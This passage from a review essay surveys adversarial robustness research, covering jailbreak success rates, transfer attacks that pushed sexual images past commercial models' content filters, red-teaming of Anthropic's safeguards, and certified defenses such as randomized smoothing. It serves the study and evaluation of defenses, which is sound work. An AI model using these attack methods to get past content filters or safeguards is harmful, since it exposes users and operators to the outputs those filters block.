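That conclusion is weaker than the subtitle's and fits the evidence better. If researchers can't measure robustness well, they can't tell whether it has improved, which is different from knowing that it hasn't. Part of the argument is also out of date. Rando and colleagues write that people still find better attacks on language models than programs do. But the search program that Nasr and colleagues ran in 2025 did about as well as a strong individual, and in *Claudini*, AI agents improved on every published algorithm they started from. Better automated attacks would make defenses easier to evaluate.

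### Reasons for more optimism

Rando and colleagues discuss four objections to their own view.

One explanation for why the field looks less successful is that it has moved from toy problems to real ones, which made this inevitable. Researchers could have set limits for language models like the 8/255 bound on pixel changes in images, such as allowing only jailbreaks of a fixed length, but they mostly chose to study attackers without limits. Rando and colleagues accept that a paper demonstrating a real danger is useful even if its definitions are vague. They think scientific understanding requires narrower, measurable problems, and ask researchers to state in each paper whether they aim to demonstrate a real danger or to advance scientific understanding.

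The toy problem has since turned out to matter in practice. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) attacked commercial AI models that can read pictures. They had no access to the models' weights, so they altered pictures using ordinary projected gradient descent on publicly available image models, and relied on those pictures to fool the commercial models too. They made hundreds of attempts at two tasks, getting a model to mistake one person for another and getting sexual images past a content filter. Success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The technique dates from 2016. The result supports the optimists' point that simplified research can prove useful later, but it also shows that ten years of defenses had not protected leading products from a basic attack.

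Another objection is that forbidding an output may be easier than classifying correctly. A classifier has to answer "guacamole" for every picture of guacamole and never for a picture of a cat, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid giving instructions for a bomb, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that a user can split a dangerous request into harmless-looking questions. The objection is strongest when the forbidden output is specific. For example, a few lines of ordinary code can keep one known secret out of every answer, and filtering the training data can keep a small model from learning a narrow body of facts.

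A company that combines several imperfect defenses may not need a perfect one. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both. But an adaptive attacker looks for inputs that both filters miss, so the real figure may be much higher. Rando and colleagues agree that layered systems have protected users, but they worry that these systems are too complicated and secret for outsiders to test properly, and that some of the apparent safety may therefore come from obscurity.

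### Average-case and worst-case progress

Rando and colleagues think newer models may well be harder to attack than older ones in the average case, meaning that typical attacks succeed less often. They see hardly any improvement in the worst case, which depends on whether any attack succeeds at all.

Suppose a jailbreak attempt works one time in ten against an old model and one time in a thousand against a new one. Measured by the average success rate of attacks, the new model is a hundred times better, but an attacker who can make 10,000 independent attempts is almost certain to succeed against either.

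Progress in stopping the average attack still protects against casual attackers, but it matters less as models become more capable, because a single successful attack may then do great harm.

The best evidence of progress against worst-case attacks comes from the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested at Anthropic. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it without fully defeating it. The system covers only a few kinds of weapons, and the attackers couldn't see the weights, but the result still makes it hard to argue that there has been no progress.

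### Robust accuracy since 2018

Image defenses have a long record against which to check the pessimistic argument. In 2018, the best defense that Athalye and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 kept 47% accuracy at the 8/255 bound. By 2023, the best model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, reached 71%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised this to 74%, and another 2024 model reached 75.28%. The comparison with 2018 is approximate because the leaderboard uses AutoAttack, which didn't exist then.

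*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's models with ordinary classifiers that had no adversarial training. The table shows the most robust model in each category.

| Pictures | Allowed change | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without attack | Best ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (L∞) | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 (L2) | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
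| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 (L∞) | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 (L∞) | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the share of pictures that an attacker can cause a network to misclassify has roughly halved since 2018, from 53% to 25%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures has also risen, from 87.3% for the network of Mądry and colleagues to 93.6%. Defenses have therefore improved, though slowly for such a simple task. In the ImageNet tests, the attacker may change each picture only half as much. When Bunzel published the comparison in July 2026, the newest model on the leaderboard was from 2024, perhaps partly because many researchers had moved to language models.

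Making a classifier robust still reduces its accuracy. The last column somewhat exaggerates this loss because the best ordinary classifiers often have better designs. When Bunzel compared robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar design, the robust ones were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average.

Most of the gain came from larger-scale adversarial training. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million artificial ones. They also fitted formulas to the results of many training runs and used them to predict that, with further scaling, accuracy under attack will level off at about 90%, and that getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Their own model took a little over 10²¹, roughly a billionth of that. They conclude that researchers need better training methods and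 network designs, whose effects the formulas can't predict.

The missing 10% may be due to the pictures rather than the classifiers. In a small test, people also got only about 90% of the attacked pictures right. The pictures are so small and blurry that a change within the bound can make a horse stop looking like a horse. Human performance is therefore a better target than a perfect score. Today's best model is about 15 points below human performance and 25 points below a perfect score.

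### What certified defenses guarantee

All these figures are upper bounds, which a better attack could lower. A certified defense comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer, so it gives a lower bound.

One method is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, put on a firm mathematical footing. The defender adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy with an ordinary network *f*, and returns the most common label:

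$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ \Pr\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here σ is the strength of the noise. A small change to the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote can't change much, whatever the network does. If the winning label gets a share *p_A* of the votes and the runner-up gets *p_B*, the answer stays the same for every change with an L2 length below

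$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.5 and the vote is 90% to 10%, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so the certified radius *R* is 0.64. A vote of 99% to 1% raises *R* to 1.16.

Several of the defenses that failed in 2018 also altered pictures at random, but they relied on the attacker failing to find a useful gradient. Smoothing's guarantee follows from the vote, so it holds even if the attacker finds one.

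Certifying a picture is slow. Cohen and colleagues estimated the vote for each picture from 100,000 noisy copies, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture and left up to a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. At a radius of 0.5, they certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet pictures, with 67% accuracy on unaltered pictures. Stronger noise extends the radius but makes the pictures harder to recognize. At a radius of 1, the figures fell to 37% and 57%.

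In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) raised the result to 71% at a radius of 0.5. They used an image-generating model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it, and relied only on existing networks, without further training.

A faster method limits how sensitive the network can be. A network's Lipschitz constant *L* is the most that its scores can change per unit of change in the input. If the designers build the network so that they know *L*, the certified L2 radius is

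$$R = \frac{\text{highest score} - \text{second-highest score}}{L\sqrt{2}}$$

With *L* = 1 and a gap of 0.7 between the scores, the radius is about 0.49. The network only has to process the picture once, and the guarantee doesn't depend on chance. The drawback is lower accuracy. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built such a network with two billion weights. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1 was 22.4%, up from 14.2% for an earlier network of this kind, but it classified only 41.0% of unaltered pictures correctly.

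The certified changes are also very small. If an attacker spreads an L2 change of 0.5 evenly over an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each color value changes by a third of a step on a 255-step scale. The 4/255 bound in the table allows each value to change by four steps, twelve times as much. The 71% certified accuracy therefore can't be compared with the 62.12% accuracy under attack.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with a known Lipschitz constant, stresses that a certificate guarantees that an answer is stable, but not that it is correct. If a network confidently mistakes a cat for a dog, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake on all similar pictures.

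These proofs don't carry over easily to language models. Attention, the operation these models use to relate the words in a text to one another, has no fixed Lipschitz constant. Researchers have certified some text classifiers against a limited number of edits, but someone writing a jailbreak can replace the entire text.

### What changed in testing

Attacks improved how researchers test image defenses more than they improved the defenses. Adaptive tests became normal, more designers released code, and AutoAttack and RobustBench made the results easy to compare. These changes also helped defenders see that adversarial training kept improving while most other ideas failed.

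A defense can pass a shared test such as AutoAttack without being robust. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), researchers placed a small extra network in front of a classifier, which masked its gradients even though the model was fully differentiable. Attacks that don't use gradients could still succeed against one such model, but they failed against several combined at random. AutoAttack's version for randomized defenses uses only gradient attacks, so it can badly overestimate the robustness of such a combination.

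The maintainers of the RobustBench leaderboard therefore accept stronger attacks and adaptive tests from outsiders. Such tests would be useful for the current leaders. The top models in all four categories take an adversarially trained network and add MeanSparse, a step that removes small variations in the network's activations. This could also hide gradients. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, wrote an adaptive attack, and most of the improvement survived it, but they ran it on a much smaller network than those of the top models.

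The habit of adaptive testing did not carry over to language models, where many designers went back to fixed lists of attacks. This is partly because language models have no equivalent of AutoAttack that a designer can run in an afternoon.

### How much does one break rule out?

Whether the field learns from a break depends on what the break rules out, which is sometimes only one implementation. Brau and colleagues describe exploitable errors in a program for certifying networks. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST pictures at a radius of 1.58, although attackers could find far more adversarial examples within that radius than the certificates allowed. The theorem behind the program was still true. One common error in such programs is to estimate the Lipschitz constant with a method that approaches the true value from below. If the program stops early, its estimate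 is too small and the certified radius is too large.

To show that an idea itself is at fault, attackers have to correct any such errors and succeed again. They also need evidence that the attack defeats the mechanism meant to provide the protection, not just a poor choice of settings. Thermometer encoding is a good example because adversarial training worked better without it. A designer could still propose a different encoding, but would have to explain why it should do better.

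To draw a conclusion about a whole class of defenses, researchers need to find a weakness that every defense in it shares and an attack that depends only on that weakness. Athalye and colleagues met this standard fairly well, since their methods worked on defenses that hid gradients in quite different ways. Zloczower and colleagues sorted defenses meant to resist fine-tuning by their training objectives. Such sorting suggests which defenses may share a weakness, but researchers still have to attack examples of each type.

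Analogies between fields are weaker evidence. Rando and colleagues point out that detectors based on the internal activations of image classifiers failed in 2017, and they expect similar defenses for language models to fail too. The failures of circuit breakers and JBShield fit this prediction. But a probe needs to be tested separately if it works alongside other safeguards and the attacker can't see its activations, because that is a different threat model.

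Cohen and colleagues proved that their certified radius is the largest the vote can justify. For any larger change, there is some network that produces the same vote, but the change would alter its smoothed answer. A cleverer analysis of the same vote therefore can't certify a larger radius, but Carlini and colleagues later certified many more pictures by using a base network that handled noise better.

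Past breaks cannot show that every future defense will fail. To draw that conclusion, researchers would need a reason to think that the defenses tried so far are typical of those they could invent, and attackers usually choose targets because they look breakable or illustrate a particular flaw. Adversarial training survived the attacks of 2018 and has improved since, so it is a counterexample to the claim that every defense fails.
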